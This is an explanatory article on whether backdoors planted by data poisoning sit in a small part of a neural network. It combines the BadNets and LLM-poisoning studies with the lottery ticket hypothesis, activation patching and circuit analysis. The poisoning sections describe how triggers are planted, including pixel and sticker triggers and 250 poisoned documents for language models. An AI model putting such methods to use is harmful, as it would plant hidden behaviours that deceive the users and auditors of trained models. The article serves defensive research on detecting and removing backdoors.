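# Lottery tickets and backdoors: is a poisoned trigger carried by a small part of a neural network?

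## Poisoned training, triggers and the parts of a network

A backdoor in a neural network is a behaviour that somebody plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, an image classifier might label photographs correctly unless they contain a certain sticker, or a language model might write ordinary text unless the prompt contains a certain phrase. The usual accuracy tests do not reveal the backdoor because the network behaves normally without the trigger.

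It is much less obvious where in the network such a behaviour sits. A natural guess is that it occupies some small part, separate from the parts that produce the network's normal behaviour. The lottery ticket hypothesis makes this guess more tempting, because it says that a large network contains a small subnetwork that can match the full network's performance when trained alone. Judging the guess requires knowing what the parts of a network are and how researchers find out what a part does.

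### Weights, neurons and masks

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, arranged in layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron computes one number, its activation. It multiplies every number coming from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function (often one that turns negative numbers into zero). For a whole layer $i$ at once:

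$$a_i = \phi(w_i\, a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_{i-1}$ denotes the activations of the previous layer, $w_i$ the weights, $b_i$ the biases, and $\phi$ the non-linear function. In an image classifier, the first layer takes in pixels and the last layer gives a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the label. Many image classifiers are convolutional, which means their early layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image.

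Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, each reducing the gap between the network's outputs and the correct labels on some examples. Nobody assigns a job to any particular weight, so researchers have to find out afterwards which weights produce a given behaviour.

All the weights of a network can be written as one long list $\theta$. A mask $m$ is a list of zeros and ones of the same length, and $m \odot \theta$ is the entry-by-entry product. If $\theta = (0.8, -0.1, 0.5, 0.02)$ and $m = (1, 0, 1, 0)$, then $m \odot \theta = (0.8, 0, 0.5, 0)$. This mask removes two of the four weights, a sparsity of 50%, and the remaining weights form a subnetwork. A mask can also remove a whole neuron by zeroing every weight that leads out of it. *Quarantine* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a study of what pruning does to backdoored image classifiers, uses this notation.

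### Planting a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means tampering with the training examples so that ordinary training produces the backdoor. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the standard example. A customer pays someone else to train a network, receives the finished weights, and checks the accuracy on images that the trainer never had access to. A dishonest trainer wants the network to pass this check and still wants to control what it does when a trigger appears.

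The customer fixes the architecture in advance, so the trainer has to fit both the customer's task and the backdoor into the weights of a single network. This would be easy if the trainer could add parts. One network could do the customer's task, a second could detect the trigger, and a final layer could override the first network's answer whenever the second detected the trigger. The backdoor would then be separate from the rest, and anyone who found the second network could delete it.

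Gu and colleagues first did this with a classifier of handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images and brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, a corner that is always dark in the originals. They gave each copy the attacker's chosen label, such as "5" for a picture of a 1, added the copies to the training set, and retrained the network. For some attacks, they had to change the step size or batch size to get training to converge. In the poisoned set, only the bright pixel predicts the false label, so the network learns to associate the pixel with that label.

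They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The honest network was 99.5% accurate on clean images, and the backdoored networks' error was at most 0.17 percentage points higher. The backdoored networks gave stamped images the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. The attack still worked when stamped images made up only 10% of the training set. The network is small, with about 280,000 weights (calculated from its layer sizes, excluding biases), so about 2,800 would remain at 99% sparsity.

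Gu and colleagues next tested street signs, using a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower as the trigger, each about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored networks labelled more than 90% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues then stuck a Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

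They also looked for the trigger inside these networks, and their findings partly support the guess that a separate part handles it. In the digit classifier, some first-layer filters appeared to respond specifically to the trigger. In the street-sign network they found no such filters, but they found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active, on average, only when the trigger was present.

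To test whether these neurons mattered, they multiplied the neurons' input weights by a factor $k$ and retrained the final layers on Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The Swedish network's accuracy on triggered images fell from 61.6% without amplification to 30.8% with $k = 100$, so the neurons do influence the triggered behaviour. But accuracy on clean images also fell, from 74.9% to 59.4%, which is hard to explain if clean images don't activate those neurons. Probably some clean images activated them weakly, and averaging over many images hid it. Amplifying the neurons also doesn't show what happens when they are switched off.

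### Measuring a backdoor

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Let $f$ be the network, $T$ the operation that adds the trigger to an image, and $t$ the label that the attacker wants. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{x\in D'}\mathbf{1}[f(T(x))=t]$$

where $D$ is the test set with its true labels $y$, $D'$ is the set of images on which one tries the trigger, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. ASR stands for attack success rate. An attacker wants both numbers high.

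An invented test set has 1,000 images, 100 in each of ten classes, and the attacker's label is "ship". The network labels 940 of the untouched images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 94%. If the trigger is stamped on the 900 images that do not show ships and the network labels 873 of them "ship", the attack success rate (ASR) is 873/900, or 97%.

Authors differ on what belongs in $D'$. *BITE* (2022), a study of text backdoors, leaves out items that already have the target label, as in the calculation above. Chen and colleagues instead divide by the total number of test samples. This makes little difference for a backdoor that works. If 98 of the 100 stamped ships also come out as "ship", the ASR over all 1,000 images is 97.1%. The difference is larger for a network with no backdoor. If such a network labels 95 of the ships and 9 of the other 900 images as "ship", with or without the trigger,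 its ASR is 1% excluding the ships and 10.4% including them.

Even with the ships left out, the rate does not fall to zero, because networks trained entirely on clean labels also make mistakes. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) reports that such networks classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer, but 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats.

A high ASR can mislead too. A network that classifies every image as "ship" has an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 10%, but it has no backdoor in any useful sense, because the trigger doesn't change its output. A heavily pruned network's clean accuracy may have collapsed, so showing that the trigger still works requires comparing the network's outputs with and without it.

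### Language models and the parts of a transformer

Poisoning also works on language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing in documents where a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. At every size, 250 such documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. Anthropic, which took part in the work, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as bypassing safety guardrails.

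A training step on one poisoned document can adjust weights throughout the model, so we can't infer that a finished backdoor depends on only a few weights, even if only a few documents were used to plant it.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. This description of them follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a position in the sequence. An embedding turns each token into a vector. This vector is the start of the residual stream at that position, a running total to which each layer adds its output. After the last layer, an unembedding turns the vector at each position into a score for each possible next token.

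Each block of a transformer contains two kinds of component:

- Attention heads move information between positions. A head takes information from the residual stream at some positions and adds a transformed version of it at another; how much it takes from each position depends on what the vectors there contain. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs simply add up.
- An MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") consists of ordinary neurons and works on each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

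If a trigger phrase appears at one position and the model produces its gibberish ten tokens later, at least one attention head must have carried information away from the phrase, because only attention moves information between positions in a transformer. This doesn't show how many heads are involved, or whether they also carry other information.

The residual stream makes it harder to say what counts as a "part" of a network. All the layers pass information through it, and they can keep different pieces of information separate by using different directions in the vector space. The signal that a trigger is present may therefore lie along a direction that mixes hundreds of coordinates, rather than in any single coordinate or neuron. A backdoor could then involve only a few directions but depend on many weights.

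### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means removing or overwriting a component to see what the network can no longer do. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) ablated chosen units in one 512-unit layer of a scene-recognition network by forcing their output to zero. With all its units, the network could tell ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. This fell to 64.0% without the four units that mattered most for ski resorts, and to 53.5% without the top twenty. Accuracy over all scene classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

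A defender would hope for roughly the same result with a trigger in place of the ski resort. But the ski resort is an ordinary class that the network learned from unpoisoned data, so the result doesn't show that backdoors behave the same way.

Ablation is imprecise because one activation can hold several kinds of information, and zeroing it destroys them all. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a language model completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model holds information that the text is English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. If ablating a component spoils the answer, the loss of any of these might be the reason.

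Activation patching avoids this problem by copying an activation from another run of the same model. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites a single activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved one. If the scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark, since only the landmark differs between the prompts. Repeating this for every layer shows where the information is. Copying activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt instead would show where the model represents the language.

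For a backdoor, the natural pair of prompts to compare is one with the trigger and the same prompt without it. Copying an activation from the triggered run into the ordinary run tests whether that activation is enough to set off the planted behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can give quite different results. They also point out that an activation late in the model already includes the results of earlier layers, so a successful patch there does not mean that the late component produced the behaviour by itself.

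### Three readings of one question

The claim that a small part of the network holds the trigger can mean three things. The part is sufficient if triggered inputs still produce the attacker's output when everything else is removed. It is necessary if the trigger stops working once the part is removed. It is selective if it does nothing besides carry the trigger, so that removing it leaves clean accuracy unchanged.

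A network can have one of these properties without the others. If it contains two separate detectors for the same trigger, either may be enough to activate the backdoor, in which case removing only one changes nothing. Removing the first layer of an image classifier stops any backdoor, but it also stops the network from classifying ordinary images.

If a trigger uses its own part of the network, someone who suspects a backdoor in a downloaded model can look for that part, cut it out and keep the model. If the trigger relies on weights that ordinary inputs also need, or is spread thinly across the whole network, cutting enough to stop it damages the model. The defender then needs another remedy, such as further training on clean data. When Souly and colleagues tried this on a planted language-switching backdoor, it weakened the backdoor only slowly.

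## What the lottery ticket hypothesis says

Researchers have long been able to shrink, or prune, a trained network by deleting its smallest weights and training the rest a little further. The result is often less than a tenth of the original size and just as accurate. The usual reason given for training the large network first was that a pruned network trained from the start with fresh random weights tends to end up less accurate than the original. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that the fresh random weights caused this loss of accuracy, not the pruned pattern of connections.

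### The hypothesis and its three conditions

Suppose a network starts from random weights $\theta_0$. Its loss on held-out validation data reaches its lowest point at training step $j$, when its test accuracy is $a$. Now apply a mask $m$ to the same starting weights and train $m \odot \theta_0$ on the same data, keeping the removed weights at zero. This smaller network reaches its lowest validation loss at step $j'$, with test accuracy $a'$. According to the hypothesis, there is a mask for which

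$$a' \ge a, \qquad j' \le j, \qquad \|m\|_0 \ll |\theta|$$

Here $\|m\|_0$ is the number of ones in the mask and $|\theta|$ is the number of weights in the full network. The subnetwork must be at least as accurate as the full network, take no longer to train, and have far fewer weights. Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket because its random starting weights happen to be ones it can learn from. A larger network contains more possible subnetworks, so it is more likely to contain a winning ticket.

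A winning ticket is part of an untrained network. It still needs training before it does the task well.

### Iterative magnitude pruning

Frankle and Carbin's method for finding winning tickets goes as follows:

1. Draw random weights $\theta_0$ and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Remove the 20% of the remaining weights that are now closest to zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their values in $\theta_0$.
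5. Go back to step 2 with the smaller network, and stop at the desired sparsity.

For example, suppose four weights start at $(0.3, -0.4, 0.2, 0.6)$ and end training at $(0.8, -0.1, 0.5, 0.02)$. Removing half of them gives the mask $(1, 0, 1, 0)$, and the ticket starts from $(0.3, 0, 0.2, 0)$. The fourth weight started as the largest, but the method removes it because training shrank it almost to zero. So the mask contains information from the training data, even though the ticket's starting weights do not.

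After $n$ rounds, $0.8^n$ of the weights remain, or about 3.5% after 15 rounds and 0.05% after 34. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) gives the general formula. If each round removes a share $p$ of the remaining weights, the sparsity (the total share removed) after $n$ rounds is $1-(1-p)^n$.

The method takes a lot of computation because every round trains a network from the beginning. Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, calculate that removing about 90% of the weights takes 11 rounds, or 1,760 passes through the training data if each round takes 160. One can also remove the weights in a single round, but Frankle and Carbin found smaller winning tickets by removing them gradually.

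### The original experiments

The simplest network they tried was Lenet, a fully connected classifier of handwritten digits with 266,000 weights. With 21% of the weights left, it reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network did. Its test accuracy rose as they pruned it, by more than 0.3 percentage points with 13.5% of the weights left, and fell back to the full network's level at 3.6%. That is about 9,500 weights, after 15 rounds. (The plain formula gives 3.5%, but Frankle and Carbin pruned the output layer at half the rate of the others.)

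To test whether the starting weights mattered, Frankle and Carbin kept each ticket's mask and drew new random weights for it. These networks learned more slowly and fell below the full network's accuracy with 21.1% of the weights left, whereas the tickets didn't fall below it until 2.9% were left. The pattern of connections alone therefore doesn't explain why the Lenet tickets learn so well.

They then moved to CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and to three convolutional networks with two, four and six convolutional layers. Frankle and Carbin's best results were:

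| Network | Weights | Greatest speed-up in learning | Greatest gain in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-2 | 4.3 million | 3.5 times, with 8.8% of weights left | 3.4 points, with 4.6% left |
| Conv-4 | 2.4 million | 3.5 times, with 9.2% left | 3.5 points, with 11.1% left |
| Conv-6 | 1.7 million | 2.5 times, with 15.1% left | 3.3 points, with 26.4% left |

All three stayed above the full network's average accuracy as long as more than 2% of the weights remained.

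The method worked less well on deeper networks. Frankle and Carbin tried VGG-19, with 20 million weights, and ResNet-20 (which they called ResNet-18), with 271,000. At the usual learning rate of 0.1, which sets the size of the training steps, the method found no winning tickets in either network. The pruned networks did no better than pruned networks with new random weights. At a rate of 0.01, the method worked on ResNet-20, but the best tickets reached 89.5% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for the full network trained at 0.1.

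Warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero at the start of training, helped in finding winning tickets. With warmup, they appeared in VGG-19 at a learning rate of 0.1, using as little as 1.5% of the weights. They also appeared in ResNet-20 at a rate of 0.03, but never at 0.1.

### Rewinding and linear mode connectivity

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, offered an explanation for these failures and a way to avoid them. They changed step 4 of the method to reset the surviving weights to their values at some early training step $k$, rather than to their values before training. This is called rewinding.

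Their explanation concerns chance events during training. A network sees its training examples in random order, often with random changes such as shifts or flips, so two runs from the same starting weights end at different final weights. To measure how much this matters, Frankle and colleagues copied a network at step $k$ and trained both copies to the end with different random orders, which gave final weights $W_1$ and $W_2$. They then mixed the two sets of weights in varying proportions and measured the error $\mathcal{E}$ of each mixture. The error barrier is the highest error along this line minus the average error of its two ends:

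$$\sup_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \mathcal{E}\big(\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha) W_2\big) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{E}(W_1) + \mathcal{E}(W_2)\big)$$

Suppose the two copies misclassify 8% and 9% of the test images, and the worst mixture misclassifies 40%. The barrier is then 31.5 percentage points, and the two runs have reached quite different solutions. If the barrier is about zero, the two trained networks are linearly mode connected, meaning that no mixture on the straight line between them is noticeably worse than they are. Frankle and colleagues call a network stable from step $k$ if the barrier is below 2 percentage points.

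Of the full networks tested, only LeNet was stable from the start. ResNet-20 became stable after 2,000 steps, or 3% of its training. ResNet-50, a larger network trained on ImageNet photographs, became stable after 20% of its training. The pruned subnetworks became stable sooner, after 0.8% of training for ResNet-20 and 5.5% for ResNet-50.

At very high sparsity, a pruned subnetwork matched the full network's accuracy only if it was stable. ResNet-20 with 16.8% of its weights, reset to their values at step 0, fell 3.2 points short of the full network's 91.7% accuracy, and randomly chosen subnetworks of the same size did just as well. When Frankle and colleagues instead reset the weights to their values from roughly the step at which the subnetwork became stable, it reached full accuracy at the standard learning rate of 0.1. Stability and full accuracy coincide closely across several networks,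 though this doesn't establish that instability causes the loss of accuracy.

How much such a result means depends on how sparse the subnetwork is. With more than 80% of its weights left, ResNet-20 has so much spare capacity that even a random choice of weights matches the full network. Between 80% and 13.4%, only the subnetworks from magnitude pruning match it, and below 13.4% none did at any rewinding step tested. For VGG-16, which has about 50 times as many weights, the corresponding limits are 16.8% and 1.2%. The minimum size of a ticket therefore depends heavily on how oversized the network was for its task.

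Rewinding also weakens the hypothesis. The success of a subnetwork rewound to step 500 depends on more than its initial random weights, because the whole network was trained for the first 500 steps. Frankle and colleagues therefore call it a "matching" subnetwork and use "winning ticket" only for subnetworks rewound to step 0, although *One Loop, Two Gains* and other later papers use "winning ticket" for both.

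### The strong version: subnetworks that need no training

An untrained network also contains subnetworks that do a task without having their weights adjusted. Later papers, such as *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026), call them strong lottery tickets. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, found them with an algorithm called edge-popup. It gives each weight a score and uses only the highest-scoring weights in each layer, for instance the top 30%. Training changes the scores but not the weights. A weight's score rises when its contribution would push the next neuron's input in the direction that reduces the loss. The scores of unused weights are updated too, so a weight dropped early can come back.

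Ramanujan and colleagues applied this to a Wide ResNet-50 with random weights. A subnetwork with 30% of the weights, or 20.6 million, classified 73.3% of ImageNet test images correctly, matching a trained ResNet-34, which has 21.8 million weights. The random weights in each layer all had the same size, with random signs. When the weights were normally distributed instead, accuracy fell to 68.0%. Training the whole Wide ResNet-50 gives 78.1%.

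Accuracy also depends on the share of weights kept. On CIFAR-10, it was best with 30% to 70% of the weights and fell to chance as the share approached 100%. Ramanujan and colleagues attribute this to the number of subsets the search can choose from, which is greatest when it keeps half the weights.

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proved that such subnetworks exist for networks of ReLU neurons, which turn negative sums into zero. Take any target network $F$ with $l$ layers and bounded weights, and a random network with $2l$ layers. If the random network is wide enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ it contains a subnetwork $\tilde{G}$ with

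$$\sup_{\|x\| \le 1} \big|\tilde{G}(x) - F(x)\big| \le \epsilon$$

The required width grows polynomially with the size of the target and with $1/\epsilon$, but the subnetwork needs only a constant factor more weights than the target.

The proof builds the target out of random parts. Writing $\sigma$ for the ReLU function, a target weight $w$ acting on an input $x_i$ satisfies

$$w x_i = \sigma(w x_i) - \sigma(-w x_i)$$

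so two ReLU neurons, one adding to the sum and one subtracting from it, can stand in for one weight. A random neuron will do if the product of its incoming and outgoing weights happens to be close enough to the desired value. With $d$ inputs, the chance of this is of the order of $\epsilon/d$ for each candidate, so a layer with many more than $d/\epsilon$ neurons very probably contains the ones needed. The mask keeps those connections and removes the rest. Repeating this for every neuron reproduces a whole layer of the target using two random layers, which is why the random network has to be twice as deep.

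Malach and colleagues also show that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can be guaranteed to find the best mask. The theorem covers removing individual weights. The result is much weaker when only whole neurons can be removed from a random network with one hidden layer, and such subnetworks cannot efficiently approximate even a single ReLU neuron.

A similar approach works in transformers. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) built a working translation model by applying a different mask to the same random weight matrix in each layer. With a pre-trained embedding, the model reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one translation benchmark and 92% of a larger one's score on another.

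A subnetwork can therefore do something that the whole network does not. With all its random weights in place, the Wide ResNet-50 does no better than chance. For example, a network that computes $x - x$ always outputs zero, but removing the second connection leaves a network that outputs $x$. The ability to recognise photographs came from the mask, which the search chose using labelled photographs. The target in Malach and colleagues' theorem could also be a backdoored classifier, so a sufficiently large random network that has never been trained on a poisoned example also contains a subnetwork with a backdoor. Anyone who finds a subnetwork that performs some behaviour still has to show that the full network performs it, and that it uses those weights to do so.

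### Does it matter which weights remain?

Critics of the original hypothesis have mainly asked whether winning tickets keep their advantage under proper training, and whether their weights are special in any way.

Ma and colleagues repeated the ResNet-20 experiment at a learning rate of 0.005. With the original training length of about 78 passes through the data, the full network reached 88.0% accuracy, the ticket 87.1%, and the same mask with new random weights 80.3%. With 160 passes, they reached 89.6%, 87.4% and 82.9%, so the gap between the full network and the ticket grew from 0.9 to 2.2 points. At a learning rate of 0.1, the full network reached 92.3%, and the original starting weights no longer gave the ticket any advantage. Ma and colleagues propose that a real winning ticket should match a well-trained network, and they found none that did.

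*Lottery Ticket Preserves Weight Correlation* (2021) has a similar pair of results and attributes the effect largely to a low learning rate, whose small steps keep the final weights correlated with the initial ones, so the initial values still matter at the end. Frankle and Carbin had tested the related idea that the ticket's weights start out close to their final values, and found that they move further than other weights do. Both findings can be true, since a weight can grow a lot and still keep its sign.

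Rewinding partly answers this criticism, because rewound subnetworks of ResNet-20 match the full network's accuracy at a learning rate of 0.1. Ma and colleagues reasonably treat rewinding as a separate technique. For deep networks trained in the standard way, there is evidence that small trainable subnetworks exist early in training, but the evidence that they exist before training starts is weak.

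Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, tested whether the mask itself matters. They pruned networks using junk data, with random labels and shuffled pixels, and then trained the resulting tickets on the real CIFAR-10 images. These tickets did as well as tickets pruned on the real data. They also shuffled the masks of normal tickets within each layer, changing which weights each layer kept but not how many, and this made no difference either.

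They therefore skipped the search and picked the weights at random, using a simple formula to set what share of each layer to keep, with a smaller share in deeper layers. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 at 98% sparsity reached 89.1% accuracy with such a random ticket and 88.9% with a ticket from magnitude pruning. For VGG-19 on the harder CIFAR-100, the random ticket reached 69.0% at the same sparsity, while the magnitude-pruned ticket scored 1%, no better than guessing. Su and colleagues note that at very high sparsity, magnitude pruning can leave some layers with hardly any weights.

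If a random choice of weights works equally well, the subnetwork is small but has no particular location in the network, which is a serious problem for treating a ticket as a location. However, Su and colleagues mostly pruned in one round and trained at a learning rate of 0.1, where Frankle and colleagues also found that resetting to step 0 gives no advantage. Their tickets at 98% sparsity didn't match the 94.6% accuracy of the full ResNet-32, so they weren't winning tickets. They also tested pruned networks that keep their trained weights and repeat the full learning-rate schedule. At 98% sparsity these reached 90.8%, and shuffling the weights within each layer reduced this to 88.5%, so the particular weights do matter once they have had some training.

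There is stronger evidence that a newer method finds special subnetworks near the start of training. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) reports a search whose tickets pass sanity checks of this kind. At 99.3% sparsity, which leaves about 1,900 weights in a ResNet-20, its tickets reached 74.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 68.3% for pruning with rewinding. The search took 7.9 minutes, while pruning with rewinding took 95.2. Both accuracies are far below the roughly 92% of a full ResNet-20.

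Even where the particular weights matter, many other sets of weights may work equally well. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, studied very small networks where they could see how each row of weights encodes a feature. When they retrained a ticket, the same kind of code often reappeared on a different row. They conclude that a ticket preserves a family of possible codes rather than particular weights. Networks of ordinary size may behave differently.

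### Tickets in language models

Experiments on language models usually start from a model already pre-trained on a large body of text. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020) used the pre-trained weights of BERT, a transformer with 110 million parameters, as $\theta_0$. They ran iterative magnitude pruning separately for each of several language tasks, removing 10% of the weights per round.

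They found winning tickets for every task, at sparsities between 40% and 90%, without rewinding to a later training step. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the full model scored 82.4% and a ticket at 70% sparsity scored 82.6%. A random mask of the same sparsity scored 67.5%, and the ticket's mask with new random weights scored 61.0%. On the question-matching task QQP, a ticket at 90% sparsity scored 90.0% and a random mask 76.3%. The only other 90% ticket, on WNLI, is weaker evidence. The full model scored only 54.9% on that task and a random mask 53.5%, so there was hardly any performance to preserve.

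A subnetwork that trained well on one task usually trained worse than the full model on another. The exception was the subnetwork found using BERT's own pre-training task, filling in missing words. At 70% sparsity, it worked for the other tasks too.

*When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020), written at the same time, examines what happens when entire attention heads and MLP layers are removed, as well as single weights. Chen and colleagues report that its "good" and "bad" subnetworks made of whole components performed about equally well after training. A difference between subnetworks that is clear when single weights are removed can therefore disappear when whole components are removed.

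Work on current large language models has moved further from the idea of a single special subnetwork. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) studies reinforcement learning in which an automatic check, such as a test of a mathematical answer, provides the reward. It reports that pre-trained large language models contain many sparse subnetworks that suffice for this kind of training, and that a large enough random subset of the parameters reliably works. This is probably because pre-training has already given the model most of the abilities it needs, so the extra training can succeed in many ways. If so, the result is weak evidence about tickets in networks that start from random weights.

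Research on the original hypothesis is past its peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) concludes that, despite considerable effort, nobody has a practical way to identify winning tickets before training, though the idea has influenced other work on efficient models. It quotes Frankle himself as saying that he no longer thinks people should research lottery tickets, because other problems are more interesting.

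### What the hypothesis does not say

The hypothesis is compatible with a trained network using weights outside its winning ticket. When the full Lenet trains, all 266,000 weights can change, including the 96% outside its smallest winning ticket. The ticket is trained separately, without those weights, so its own weights generally end up at different values than in the full network. Its success shows that a network can learn the task without the other weights, but not what those weights do in the full network.

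Frankle and Carbin conjecture that ordinary training "seeks out and trains" a subset of well-initialised weights, but they say they haven't tested this. Testing it would require looking inside the full network after training, as researchers do when they search for a circuit, the set of components that produces one behaviour.

The hypothesis also doesn't imply that single behaviours have their own tickets. Its accuracy condition covers accuracy on the whole test set, and two networks that are both 94% accurate can make different mistakes. If the test set contains no triggered images, a ticket of a backdoored network can satisfy all three conditions whether or not it learns the backdoor.

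Each of BERT's task-specific masks came from a separate copy of the model trained on that task's data, so the masks don't show that different behaviours in one trained network have their own tickets. A backdoored classifier learns its trigger and its ordinary task together, in one set of weights. Pruning might still separate the two, and the *Quarantine* study's "winning Trojan ticket" is experimental evidence for this, but the lottery ticket hypothesis doesn't predict it.

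## When a small part of a network performs a behaviour

The lottery ticket hypothesis leaves open whether a small part of a trained network can perform a particular behaviour. Researchers have looked for such parts directly, mostly in unpoisoned networks. If ordinary behaviours are hard to separate from the rest of a network, a backdoor that is easy to separate would need a special explanation.

### The tests as formulas

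Let $\theta$ be the weights of a trained network and $m$ a mask that keeps only the part in question, so that $1-m$ keeps everything else. Let $b$ be the network's score on the behaviour of interest and $c$ its score on everything else. For a backdoor, $b$ would be the ASR and $c$ the clean accuracy. The part is

$$\text{sufficient if } b(m \odot \theta) \approx b(\theta)$$

$$\text{necessary if } b((1-m) \odot \theta) \ll b(\theta)$$

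$$\text{selective if } c((1-m) \odot \theta) \approx c(\theta)$$

An invented network scores $b = 96\%$ on a behaviour and $c = 94\%$ on everything else. One part of it, with 1% of the weights, scores 93% on the behaviour on its own. Without that part, the network scores 4% on the behaviour and 93.5% on everything else. The part is therefore sufficient, necessary and selective. If the network without it still scored 95% on the behaviour, the part would be sufficient but not necessary. If removing the part lowered the score on everything else to 60%, the part would not be selective.

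How close is close enough is a matter of judgement, and it helps to subtract the score $b_0$ of a network that lacks the behaviour. The share that the part recovers is then

$$\frac{b(m \odot \theta) - b_0}{b(\theta) - b_0}$$

On a yes-or-no task where guessing gives 50%, a part that scores 70% recovers only half of what a network scoring 90% has learned.

Whether the part can be called a location also depends on whether it does better than a random part of the same size, and whether it is the only such part. In a network with a lot of spare capacity, a random part may do well too, as Frankle and colleagues found for ResNet-20 with most of its weights left. If a second mask with little overlap also passes, neither mask marks the one place where the behaviour is located.

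The formulas above set the removed weights to zero, but one can replace them with other values $\rho$, which gives the network $m \odot \theta + (1-m) \odot \rho$. Experimenters have used average values and the values from before fine-tuning. When they remove neurons or attention heads, they usually replace activations in the same way, and the choice of replacement can affect the result.

A winning ticket only has to do well after being trained by itself, whereas a circuit has to produce the behaviour by itself with the weights it already has in the trained network. The circuit must be tested without further training once the rest of the network is removed, because training could teach it something that it wasn't doing before.

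### A circuit that picks out a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The task was to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name of the indirect object, here "Mary". They generated sentences from 15 templates and subtracted the model's score for the wrong name from its score for the right one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John" in a typical sentence.

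The right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. This measure is lenient because a third word may score higher than both. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) counts how often the model completes the sentence correctly, and reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small.

To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a refinement of activation patching called path patching. It replaces only what one head sends to chosen later components and leaves the head's other effects alone. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names, which have the same grammar but no right answer. This led to a circuit of 26 heads, whose main steps are:

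1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before.
2. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the attention that later heads pay to "John".
3. The "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and raise its score.

Wang and colleagues also checked individual steps. For example, they calculated what each of the three name movers would output if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads instead lower the score of the right name. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being overconfident when it is wrong.

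To test whether the circuit was sufficient, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over the three-name sentences. The score difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, which is 87% of its original value.

The circuit's size depends on how one counts it. Wang and colleagues count each head separately at each token position, which makes the circuit 1.1% of the total. If one counts whole heads, it contains 26 of the 144, or 18%. They also left all the MLP layers in place, and the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. MLP layers of the usual size contain about twice as many weights as the attention heads, so the full set of components that is enough for the task makes up most of the model.

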